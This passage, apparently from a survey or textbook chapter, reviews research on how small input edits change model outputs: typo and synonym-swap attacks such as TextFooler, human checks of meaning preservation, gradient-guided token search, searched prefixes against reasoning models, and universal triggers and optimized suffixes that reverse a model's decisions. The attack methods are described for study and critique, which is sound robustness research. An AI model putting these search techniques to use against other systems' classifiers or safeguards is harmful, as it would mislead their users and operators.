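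Most experiments with random typos make many edits at once, while discontinuity concerns the smallest edits. We can connect the two by splitting the many edits into a chain of single ones, as with the Lipschitz constant. If five typos together turn a right answer wrong under greedy decoding, and a tester adds them one at a time, at least one step must turn the answer from right to wrong. Likewise, if the five lower the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.05, at least one step must lower it by 0.18 or more.

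We can't tell from the argument at which step this happens. The decisive typo may be the fifth, and the original question may be stable under any one typo. To show that one edit to a clean text is enough, we need experiments that make only one, such as the attack on BERT by Pruthi and colleagues and the first round of the search by Gan and colleagues.

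## Synonym swaps and whether they keep the meaning

Replacing a word with a supposed synonym may change a sentence's meaning, even though it leaves no spelling mistake and can look like a milder edit than a typo. If the new meaning changes the correct answer, a model that changes its answer has made no mistake. Early experiments suggested that synonym swaps could make almost any text classifier fail, but later experiments showed that many of the swapped words were not synonyms.

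### Searching through near-synonyms

The early experiments tested classifiers that choose among a few labels, and they predate today's general-purpose language models. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked two of these classifiers. The first was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and it labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The second decided whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, a task called textual entailment. It had 83% accuracy on SNLI, a collection of short sentence pairs.

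The search needs only the classifier's label probabilities. Each step picks a random word and finds its eight nearest neighbours among word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A separate language model selects the four neighbours that best fit the context, and the search inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. A genetic algorithm applies this step to 60 copies of the text, recombines the most successful copies, and repeats this up to 20 times.

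The genetic search reversed the LSTM's label on 97% of the film reviews that the model had labelled correctly, changing an average of 14.7% of the words. That corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 90% to about 3%. A simpler greedy search, without recombination, succeeded on 52%. On the entailment task, the genetic search succeeded on 70% of correctly classified pairs and changed 23% of the words in the hypothesis.

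In one review, the search replaced "terrible" three times with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The reviewer's opinion is the same in both versions, but the label changed from negative (78.0% probability) to positive (59.8%). The probability of "negative" fell by about 38 percentage points over five swaps, or less than 8 points per swap on average. The label can therefore reverse after several swaps even if the probabilities change fairly gradually.

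Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a faster search that ranks the words first. If y is the correct label of text x, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w)

If deleting w changes the label, the score also includes the new label's gain in probability. TextFooler skips function words such as "the" and tries the other words in order of importance, starting with the most important. For each word, it lists up to 50 candidate replacements whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the word's own vector. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way. TextFooler drops candidates that have a different part of speech or make the sentence too dissimilar from the original according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one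 vector. If any remaining candidate changes the label, TextFooler uses the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the swap that most lowers p(y | x) and moves on to the next word.

The table gives the results for BERT on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
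| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

On SNLI, TextFooler changes one or two words per hypothesis. Because it never revisits an earlier choice, a different combination of swaps from the same lists could lower accuracy further, and only a robustness certificate could rule that out.

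Jin and colleagues also ran a control in which TextFooler changed the same proportion of words but chose them at random instead of by importance. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on MR, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI, so most of the damage came from targeting important words. TextFooler still searched for the most harmful replacement for each word, so the control overstates the effect of random synonyms.

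### When the new answer is right

All these figures count a changed label as an error, which is justified only if the old label is still correct for the new text. Jin and colleagues gave an example from the entailment task where it isn't. The premise is "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis is "a kid is running", which follows from it. If TextFooler changes the hypothesis to "a girl is running", it no longer follows, because the kid may be a boy. The correct label changes from "implied" to "neither", so a model that gives the new label is right but is counted as wrong.

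Other replacements for "kid" in the hypothesis show how little the size of the edit reveals.

| Replacement for "kid" | Edit distance in letters | Does the hypothesis still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| child | 3 | yes |
| youngster | 9 | yes |
| person | 6 | yes |
| girl | 3 | no |
| lid | 1 | no |

Each replacement changes one word, so the number of changed words also can't distinguish swaps that keep the correct answer from swaps that change it. "Child" and "girl" are equally far from "kid" in letters, but only "girl" changes the correct answer. The longest edit leaves the answer the same, while the shortest changes it.

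Replacing "kid" with "person" in the hypothesis changes its meaning but not the correct answer. The same swap in the premise would change the answer, since a running person need not be a kid. In a film review, even replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely affect whether the review is positive. Whether a swap is acceptable depends on the task and on the word's place in the text, so it can't be decided in advance from a list of synonyms.

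A search makes the problem worse because it tends to select swaps that change the meaning. Suppose a filter accepts 100 candidate swaps for a text. Five change the correct answer, and a good model gives the new correct answer each time. The other 95 keep the correct answer, and the model errs on one of them. In a random sample of the candidates, 95% would be acceptable on average. But the search keeps only the six swaps that change the model's output, and five of those are invalid. The fewer real errors a model makes, the larger the invalid share becomes. People therefore need to judge the swaps that the search selected.

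### What human judges made of the swaps

The first human evaluations suggested that synonym swaps usually keep the meaning. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the reviews that Alzantot and colleagues had altered, 92.3% of their responses matched the original label. For TextFooler, human labels for the original and altered texts agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. The judges also rated the similarity of each pair on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

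Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked judges whether edits preserved the meaning rather than whether the sentences were similar, arguing that two sentences can seem similar just because most of their words match. Judges answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the paper proposed a minimum average of 4 for an acceptable edit. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic search 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which is a reasonable reading of the new sentence.

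Later evaluations were harsher. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, combined human ratings of individual swaps with a probabilistic analysis to estimate that 96% to 99% of the altered texts from four attacks on BERT had not kept their meaning. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, hired annotators who accepted only 20.0% of the texts from a synonym-based attack and 31.5% of those from a typo-based attack, so typo-based attacks need human checks as well.

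The largest of these evaluations measured label and meaning separately. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people short reviews altered by nine methods. Participants correctly labelled the sentiment of 88.8% of unaltered texts and 71.9% of altered ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 points of the error on altered texts, and the other 11 points would have occurred anyway.

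Participants labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which was not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals. They labelled only 55.4% correctly for two other methods, which used a language model to propose replacements, little better than chance. Even TextFooler's texts scored only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning.

If people still give TextFooler's reviews nearly the same labels as before, changed labels can't explain why BERT failed on more than 80% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Most of those failures were real errors in sentiment. But many occurred on odd or garbled sentences whose meaning had changed, so they are poor evidence that BERT's output jumps when the input barely changes. A garbled review also contains weaker evidence about the writer's opinion, so a good classifier should become less confident about it. To measure the change in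 probabilities, an experimenter needs edits that preserve the strength of that evidence as well as the label.

### Why automatic filters let the wrong words through

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to how the attacks choose replacement words. One attack, PWWS, takes them from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym. For another sense, as when an agent recommends not travelling, WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools the synonyms from all senses, so it may change the review to "I highly urge it".

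Of 26,600 word replacements that PWWS made in news texts, only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in its intended sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word. A program assigned the senses, so these shares contain some error, but the imbalance is large.

TextFooler's source of candidates did worse by the same standard. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the adjusted vectors, an average of 0.22 were synonyms of the word in the sense used, and 1.01 were synonyms of it in another sense. About 27 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor forms of the same word according to WordNet. Chiang and Lee did not have people judge these words, some of which may fit their context well. With so few synonyms among the candidates, TextFooler relies almost entirely on its filters to preserve meaning.

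The similarity measures that attacks use are bad at checking whether a synonym swap keeps the meaning. Word-vector similarity separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but it was little help in telling the right sense of a word from a wrong one. Sentence encoders were even less sensitive. Replacing words with antonyms gave about the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing up to ten words with random common ones left the average similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often required only about 0.85.

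High similarity scores in newer studies call for the same caution. Romanou and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between the original and perturbed questions in *Brittlebench*. They also checked whether each question still contained the information needed to answer it, which is much stronger evidence about whether the meaning stayed the same.

Edit distance can't replace human judgment either. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether people gave the correct label, although texts with more alterations seemed less clear to them. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) gives "dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss" as a version of "Adversarial attacks are harmless" that people can still decipher. That version takes 11 deletions, while changing "harmless" to "harmful" takes only four single-letter edits and reverses the claim.

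Tran compared edit distance with a language model's judgement of whether two texts meant the same thing, and found a rank correlation of −0.37. Larger edits were somewhat more likely to lose the meaning, but the test used only six original texts.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by allowing only edits whose effect on the answer is clear from the task. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) does this for grade-school math problems by changing characters' names or the format of numbers, as in "$5" and "5 dollars". Names do not affect the arithmetic, and the study discarded pairs in which the change had made a problem ambiguous. This restriction leaves a much smaller set of variants, which omits most of the wording that real users vary.

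### What stricter filters leave

Morris and colleagues tested how much TextFooler's success rate depended on loose filters. The success rate is the percentage of correctly classified texts for which the search found an edit that changed BERT's answer. The researchers kept the search the same but used human ratings to choose new thresholds, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 between word vectors and 0.98 between sentence vectors. They also rejected any edit in which a grammar checker found a new error.

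| Dataset | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, stricter filters | Success, original filters | Success, stricter filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On MR, stricter filters would raise BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to about 77%. The choice of filter affected the attack's success far more than the choice of search. With the stricter filters, the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 12.0% of MR texts and TextFooler's search on 10.6%, although the genetic search queried the classifier more than 160 times as often. Removing only the threshold on word vectors raised TextFooler's success to 52.9%.

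The drop in success doesn't measure exactly how many of the original edits were invalid. Stricter filters also reject some good synonyms, which leaves fewer chances to find real errors. On the other hand, some individual edits may still have changed the meaning even with an average rating of about 4.

Many of the remaining edits did not replace a word with a synonym in the usual sense. One changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which switched BERT's label from negative to positive. Chiang and Lee explain that such edits survive because a word's other forms usually have closer vectors than its synonyms do, so a high similarity threshold favours them. The grammar checker didn't stop them either. When Chiang and Lee put more than four verbs in a sentence into the wrong form, it caught only about one error on average.

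Given this objection, the evidence supports a claim only about BERT classifiers. A search could change their answers on roughly 5% to 15% of the texts they had classified correctly. Where people rated the edits, they generally accepted them as keeping the meaning. The change from "film" to "films" is better evidence of discontinuity than most, because the only edit is one added letter and the reviewer's opinion remains clear. Its strength as evidence still depends on BERT's margin before the edit.

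### Reworded benchmarks and recent models

In the most extensive recent test, *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite benchmark questions in two ways. The lexical version replaced words with synonyms throughout the text. The syntactic version kept the words as far as possible but rearranged the sentence, for example by turning active verbs into passive ones. They then gave the same rewritten questions to 23 models with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. Because they used one rewrite of each kind per question, with no search, the results roughly measure average-case sensitivity to this particular rewriter.

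On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonym swaps lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, and syntax changes lowered it by 1.64. On SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage, synonym swaps lowered a score for overlap with the correct answer by 3.38 points, and syntax changes lowered it by 2.72. On AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions scored out of 50, the losses were 1.25 and 0.54 points, respectively.

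Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract linguistic competence. But their own example from MMLU raises the old objection that synonym swaps may not keep the meaning. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". In the lexical version, this option became "Ladder of necessities" and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit", although the rewriting model had been instructed to preserve specialist terms. A student who knew the names of the theories could reasonably hesitate. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of how often such changes occurred.

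Spoiled questions could account for much of the loss on MMLU. Suppose the rewriting made 16% of the questions answerable only by guessing among the four options, and had no effect on the rest. A model with an original accuracy of *a*% would then lose 0.16 × (*a* − 25) points. The last column of the table gives this hypothetical loss.

| Model | Original accuracy | Loss with synonyms | Loss with changed syntax | Hypothetical loss from spoiled questions |
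|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fit is close for most of these models, though Qwen3-4B lost clearly more. Nothing shows that 16% of the questions were spoiled, and sensitivity to wording could produce a similar pattern, so the losses alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The SQuAD results hint at spoiled questions, because the rewriting model had to leave the answer in the passage intact there, and synonyms did only slightly more harm than changes of syntax.

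The same ambiguity appears in automatic grading. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded student answers that a program had altered. Synonym swaps reduced the reliability of its grades more than any other edit, including typos. However, the grader was sometimes right to mark an altered answer as incorrect, because the swap had changed its meaning.

On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy when the wording changed, with a correlation of 0.84 between the loss and the logarithm of the number of parameters. A model that already scores near chance has little accuracy to lose, so this correlation doesn't show that larger models are more fragile. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less (correlations of −0.47 and −0.67).

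Kostić and colleagues call the model rankings brittle. They measured the changes in ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap places. For synonyms, τ was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. For changes of syntax, it was 0.99, 0.87 and 0.87 on the same benchmarks. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so even the lowest τ, 0.87, means only about 16 pairs swapped places.

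GPT-4.1 nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after the synonym swaps, but the margins were small. It ended with 92.0 points on the benchmark's score for similarity in meaning to the correct answer, and the four models that overtook it had between 92.1 and 92.5. Such changes in rank are a good reason not to choose between models on a difference of half a point, but they don't show that any model's behaviour changed abruptly.

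The evidence suggests that rewording a benchmark usually lowers recent models' accuracy by a few points, and that an unknown part of the larger losses comes from questions whose meaning changed. The newest models in this test date from 2025. To separate model errors from changes in meaning, researchers would need human ratings of the rewritten questions, like those Morris and colleagues collected for BERT, and would then need to count how many answers changed on the questions rated as keeping their meaning.

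## Tokens chosen by optimization, compared with random tokens

Searches limited to typos and synonyms produce edits that resemble ordinary writing. A search that can insert any token in the vocabulary has many more options, and its edits often look like nonsense. Random tokens also look like nonsense, so they make a good matched control for these edits.

### Estimating the effect of a replacement

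With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 100 tokens has about five million variants that differ from it in one token. Running a model on all of them would take a long time. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of every replacement after running the model once and computing one gradient.

Let L be the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply L rises with each number in an input vector. HotFlip originally replaced characters. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wrote the estimate in terms of token embeddings. Replacing token i with token t changes the loss by approximately

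(e_t − e_i) · ∇L

Here e_i and e_t are the embeddings of the two tokens, the gradient is taken at e_i, and the dot is the inner product. The estimate approximates the loss by its tangent plane at the current token.

Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, the current token is at (1, 1) and the gradient of the loss there is (1, 2). A token at (2.5, 2) differs from the current one by (1.5, 1), so the estimated change in loss is 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.5. Suppose the true change in loss from moving by (u, v) is u + 2v − v². This function has the same gradient, (1, 2), at the current token but curves downwards as v grows.

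| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from current token | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 1.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| B | (2.5, 2) | (1.5, 1) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| C | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| D | (1, 4) | (0, 3) | 6 | −3 |

The estimate is nearly exact for A, which is close to the current token. It ranks D first, but D is so far away that the surface has turned downwards, and choosing D would lower the loss. Running the model on the two candidates with the highest estimates would show that B gives a higher loss. Searches therefore tend to use the estimate to shortlist tokens and then test each one.

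A gradient can guide this search because the map from embeddings to probabilities is smooth, so the slope at one token carries some information about others. If a program assigned each text a random answer, one text would not help predict the answer for another, and no search could beat random trials. When gradients do help, the model must have some regularity in embedding space. But real tokens lie far apart in that space, so probabilities can change a lot between two of them even when the function is smooth. A successful search is therefore evidence that the function is steep, not that it is erratic.

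Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that read news articles one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. The search could change up to 10% of an article's characters and needed to change 4.18% on average. For more than 90% of the articles, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. A search that tried random characters, without using gradients, was much less effective.

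In one of their examples, the classifier gave an article about British politics a 75% probability of being world news. Replacing the first "p" in "opposition" with a capital B raised the probability of "business" to 94%. That left at most 6% for "world", so the total variation distance between the two outputs is at least 0.69. Readers rarely had trouble with such edits. The median accuracy of crowd workers was 87.5% on the original articles and 85.7% on altered ones.

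The classifier computes a vector for each word from its letters, and one wrong letter can move that vector far. After "local" became "loral", the words with the nearest vectors were "moral" and "coral".

Training the classifier on altered texts gave it some protection, but the amount depended on which search produced them. Training on edits from the gradient-guided search lowered that search's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. Training on edits from the rival search with random characters lowered the gradient-guided search's success rate only to 95.6%, so training on milder errors did little to protect the classifier against the most harmful ones.

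When the search replaced whole words, requiring it to preserve meaning made it much less effective. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8. With one or two swaps, the search then changed the label for only 2% of the film-review sentences that a classifier had labelled correctly. Morris and colleagues later found a similarly steep drop in success when they tightened the filters on TextFooler.

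### Searched and random tokens in the same positions

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared searched and random tokens at randomly chosen positions in 300 Wikipedia passages. At each position, the search used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens, ran the model on each, and kept the one that raised the loss most, if any did. The control put a random token in each position where the search had made a replacement.

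The loss was the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p over all tokens in the passage, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a loss of 3.92 on the clean passages, which means it typically gave the next token a probability of about 1 in 50 (e^−3.92 ≈ 0.02). The table shows the loss after each kind of edit.

| Model | 5% random | 5% searched | 30% random | 30% searched |
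|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 | 5.07 | 8.41 | 9.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 | 5.03 | 8.35 | 10.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 8.87 | 10.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

Searched tokens did more damage than random ones in every model and at both rates, but much of that damage also occurred with random tokens. At the 5% rate, random tokens raised GPT-2's loss by 0.89 and searched ones by 1.46. At the 30% rate, the increases were 4.60 and 7.11, so random tokens did a little over 60% as much damage at both rates. In the typo experiment by Gan and colleagues, random typos did about a quarter as much damage to Mistral-7B as four searched ones. The two experiments used different measures, but the contrast makes sense because a random typo usually leaves the word recognizable, while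 a random token does not.

Part of each increase in loss comes from the difficulty of predicting the inserted tokens, not from the model's reaction to them, because Chan and colleagues computed the loss on the whole altered passage. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and no model can predict a uniformly random one with an average loss below log 50,257, or about 10.8. If 5% of the tokens are random, they alone raise the average loss by at least 0.05 × (10.8 − 3.9), or about 0.35, which is some 40% of the increase that Chan and colleagues measured. Part of the search's advantage may also come from inserting tokens that were even harder to predict. With 30% searched tokens, GPT-2's loss was higher than if it had assigned every token the same probability.

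A second measure avoids this problem. Chan and colleagues let each model continue the clean and altered passages, then divided the edit distance between the two continuations by the length of the longer one. For GPT-2, this distance was 0.18 with random tokens and 0.25 with tokens chosen by search at the 5% rate, and 0.57 and 0.64 at the 30% rate. The other five models gave similar results. Tokens chosen by search still changed the continuations more than random ones, but the difference looks modest, although the search was designed to raise the loss and not this distance.

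Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the shortlist for GPT-2 at the 30% rate. When the search tested only the token with the highest estimate, the loss was 8.91, barely above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates it reached 11.65. The highest estimate alone was a poor predictor of the loss, as with candidate D in the example, and most of the increase over random tokens came from testing many candidates.

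The control drew one random token, while the search could test 50. A control that kept the worst of 50 random tokens would show how much the gradient contributed. Without it, the experiment shows only that the choice of token matters. *HotFlip* provides better evidence that gradients help, because the search it used for comparison could also test its edits on the classifier.

The largest models in this experiment have about 1.5 billion parameters, and all the text came from Wikipedia. A passage with 30% arbitrary tokens is hardly readable, and replacing even 5% can destroy important words. The results measure how far outputs move per changed token, but provide little evidence about errors on questions whose meaning has stayed the same.

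### Prefixes in front of arithmetic questions

Putting tokens in front of a question leaves its wording intact, which makes it easier to argue that the correct answer is unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, searched for three or five such tokens for each of 300 GSM8K problems, aiming to raise the probability of a particular wrong answer and lower that of the correct one.

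They compared models that write out their reasoning with latent reasoning models, which keep their intermediate steps as a few continuous vectors rather than as text. Two of the latent models, CODI and CoLaR, were built on the two models with written reasoning, so the table pairs each with its base model. Accuracy with a searched prefix is the average of three runs.

| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy, no prefix | 3 searched tokens | 5 searched tokens |
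|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | written | 40.7% | 30.2% | 25.3% |
| CODI (based on Llama) | latent | 56.0% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | written | 77.3% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| CoLaR (based on DeepSeek) | latent | 27.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is generally less robust, but part of the difference may come from the search. In a latent model, the answer depends smoothly on the prefix through every step of the reasoning, so gradients can pass from the answer back to the prefix. Written reasoning requires choosing a token at each step, and gradients cannot pass through that choice. The DeepSeek result also suggests that the search missed harmful prefixes, because five-token prefixes did no more damage than three-token ones despite offering vastly more options. The figures for written reasoning are therefore weak lower bounds on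 worst-case sensitivity.

Several controls help separate the effect of the search from the effect of putting any text before the question. In one, Chen and colleagues used 30 true but irrelevant facts as prefixes, such as "A week has 7 days." They measured the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over the facts. A comparable figure for the prefixes found by search is the accuracy with a five-token prefix divided by the accuracy without a prefix.

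| Model | Correct answers kept, irrelevant fact | Correct answers kept, 5 searched tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73% | 62% |
| CODI | 64% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 86% | 79% |
| CoLaR | 32% | 1% |

For the DeepSeek model, the searched prefix did only slightly more damage than an average fact not chosen for its effect. For CODI the difference was very large, though an average fact still eliminated more than a third of its correct answers. The control isn't closely matched, because the facts are longer than the five-token prefix and contain numbers.

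In another control, Chen and colleagues tried prefixes of five random tokens. Accuracy also fell as the number of trials grew. The latent models declined more slowly than they did with the irrelevant facts, while the two models with written reasoning declined at similar rates with both. This suggests that the latent models were especially sensitive to numbers.

The prefixes found by the search fit that explanation. About 70% of CODI's five-token prefixes contained a number, compared with 1% of Llama's. With numbers allowed, three tokens lowered CODI's accuracy from 56% to 7.8%. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using numbers, three tokens still lowered it to 26%, so most of the damage was possible without them.

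A number in front of an arithmetic problem could conceivably change its meaning. Chen and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to check whether each prefix could alter the correct answer. It flagged one of CODI's 168 three-token prefixes on GSM8K and none of the five-token ones. Human judges would have given stronger evidence, but changes in the questions' meaning are unlikely to explain losses of this size.

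Chen and colleagues swapped the reasoning between clean and altered versions of the same question to trace how the damage reached the answer. Qwen3-0.6B, which writes out its reasoning, returned to 70.3% accuracy on the altered questions when given the reasoning from the clean versions. This was almost the same as its original 70.7%, which shows that the harm had passed through the written steps. The same swap brought CODI back only to 25.7%, less than half its original accuracy, so the prefix must also have affected its answers more directly.

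In larger reasoning models, the effects of added sentences can be small enough to be hard to tell from chance. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested three added sentences on 225 mathematics problems: general advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong numerical answer. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model than those tested by Chen and colleagues, made errors on 1.5% of the unaltered problems. With the sentences added, the rate rose to 4.5%, where a problem counted as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error.

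However, three attempts also give the model three chances to make an ordinary mistake. If errors occurred independently at a rate of 1.5%, three runs without any added sentence would produce at least one error on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of the problems. The same calculation for a smaller version of R1 gives 8.2%, while the experiment found 8.0%. Ordinary errors probably cluster on hard problems, so repeated runs would add fewer new failures than this calculation assumes, and the sentences may still have had some effect. Measuring that effect would require a control with as many attempts as the experiment.

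The results for single sentences don't have this problem. The advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the suggested answer multiplied it by 2.0. The fact about cats left the error rate unchanged, although the paper's abstract says that fact more than doubled the errors. The baseline error rate was 1.5%, so doubling it means only three or four more failures among 225 problems.

Rajeev and colleagues found the three sentences by having one language model rewrite problems until a second model answered them incorrectly. They checked the rewritten problems that also misled R1 and found that only 60% had kept their original meaning. R1 made a genuine error on about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent successes were valid.

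### One string for many texts

An attacker can also search for a single string that harms a model's performance on many inputs. Wallace and colleagues called such strings universal triggers. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, so the search favoured tokens that raised the loss across the batch.

Placing three words in front of a sentence lowered an LSTM's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search for these words excluded any that express an opinion. One word lowered accuracy to 46%, and ten lowered it to 13%.

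The effect was even stronger on textual entailment. A single word in front of the hypothesis lowered accuracy on "implied" pairs from about 90% to below 2% in three models, one of which was not used in the search. But some of the words were negations, and a negation in front of "a kid is running" produces an odd sentence that a reader could fairly take to contradict the premise. Other words added a claim that the premise might not support. Because these edits can change the correct label, they fail the test illustrated by the girl and kid example in the discussion of synonyms, and the drop overstates the number of errors.

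Wallace and colleagues traced the triggers to patterns in the training data. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information with each label,

PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y)) ]

which is high if word w appears with label y more often than chance would predict. The trigger words ranked near the top for the wrong label that they produced. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and simply used words with the highest PMI for "contradiction". Three such words lowered one model's accuracy on implied pairs to between 1.5% and 3.8%, so counting words in the training data worked about as well as optimization.

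The models had learned that certain words usually go with certain labels, and they applied this rule too widely. The failure is regular because the same word pushes almost every text in the same direction. One small edit still changes the output sharply, but a tester can find the problem without a new search for each text.

Word counts could not explain the triggers as easily in reading comprehension, where the models had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. The search looked for tokens that, placed around a fixed, irrelevant phrase, would make the models choose that phrase as the answer. With these tokens and the phrase placed before the paragraph, one model gave exactly that phrase for 48% of questions beginning with "who". Adding the phrase alone was much less successful. Randomly shuffling the surrounding tokens lowered the average success rate, but the best of the shuffled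 versions came close to the original.

The models in that study date from 2019 or earlier. In a recent study, *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question about a document by giving a probability for each option. They used ten documents per task to search for a single suffix for each of nine classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article or patent. They then added the suffixes to new documents that Jev had classified correctly and confidently.

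| Addition to the document | Confident, correct decisions reversed |
|---|---|
| Neutral note | 0 of 264 |
| Searched suffix | 114 of 264 (43%) |
| Altered versions of the suffixes | at most 4% |

The controls show that the damage depended on particular words in a particular order, not on the extra length or the general kind of wording. In the full-length papers and court decisions, the suffixes made up only about 0.5% of the text. None of them named the subject of the question, so they did not change the correct answer to, for example, whether a patent is about chemistry.

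The success rate varied from 10% to 67% between tasks. One suffix, found on full research papers, also reversed 90% to 100% of decisions on five other tasks with different questions, but the average across all 72 combinations of a suffix with another task was 18%.

In 10,240 tests with emails, hand-written commands to give a wrong answer never reversed a correct decision by Jev, so a tester who used only these commands would have found it completely stable. Liu and colleagues also note that optimized suffixes can change the behaviour of safety-trained chat models, though a later study found that these suffixes transferred poorly between models.

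### How far added tokens can steer the next word

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied the same sensitivity using control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems towards a desired state. They call a token reachable from a given text if adding some string of at most k tokens before the text makes that token the most probable next one. They asked how many different next tokens an added string could produce, rather than whether an edit produces an error.

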